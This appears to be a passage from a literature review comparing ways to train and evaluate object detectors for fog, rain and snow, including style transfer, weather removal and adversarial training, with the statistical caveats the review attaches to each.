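Gupta and colleagues conclude that training on real weather works best, although it scored highest only in fog and snow. In rain, it scored 3.2 points lower than training without any bad weather. Style transfer, which copies the look of bad-weather photographs onto clear ones, had the highest average over the three conditions, at 51.0 compared with 50.2 for real weather.

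Most of these differences are too small to rank the methods. The ordinary edits raised the scores by 1.3 to 2.8 points, although the program applied each edit with a probability of only 1%. Either very rare edits are surprisingly effective or scores vary by a point or two between training runs. Such variation would also explain most of the gains from artificial weather.

The share of loss recovered is not meaningful here because the clear test images came from another dataset. The basic detector scored 47.4 on them, lower than its score in fog.

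Gupta and colleagues also tested 17 methods for removing fog, rain or snow before detection. Only two raised the detector's mAP, by 0.2 and 0.5 points, and one lowered it in fog from 50.6 to 27.3. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) cites these results to support separating an image's appearance from the information a detector needs.

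Newer work on cameras mostly continues in this direction. *UniDet-D* (2025) trains one detector on 38,312 images, a mix of clear photographs and versions with synthetic rain, fog and snow. The weather comes from existing rendering methods and ready-made snow masks, so it does not adapt to the detector's weaknesses. *FR-DETR* (2026) compares its detector with three alternatives: training directly on degraded images, restoring the images first, and training a restorer and a detector together. *C2FXNet* (2026) groups existing solutions into image enhancement, joint training on tasks such as haze removal, and adaptation to unlabelled bad-weather images, but does not list training on optimised weather.

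Kotyan and Vargas (2023), in *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors*, propose an adversarial training method intended to address weather. Their attack alters an image until the network no longer matches it to the original, and training then brings the network's internal representations of the two images back together. Although the title refers to detectors, the paper formulates the problem for image classifiers, and the attack changes pixels rather than adding weather.

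Detectors built for bad weather still need a confidence threshold, as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out, so recall matters as well as mAP. Among the detector studies in this section, only Gupta and colleagues report recall on bad-weather images. In rain, style transfer raised recall from 75.8% to 83.3%, while mAP rose by only 0.6 points. Precision fell from 78.1% to 73.7%, so part of the gain in recall may come from a more lenient threshold.
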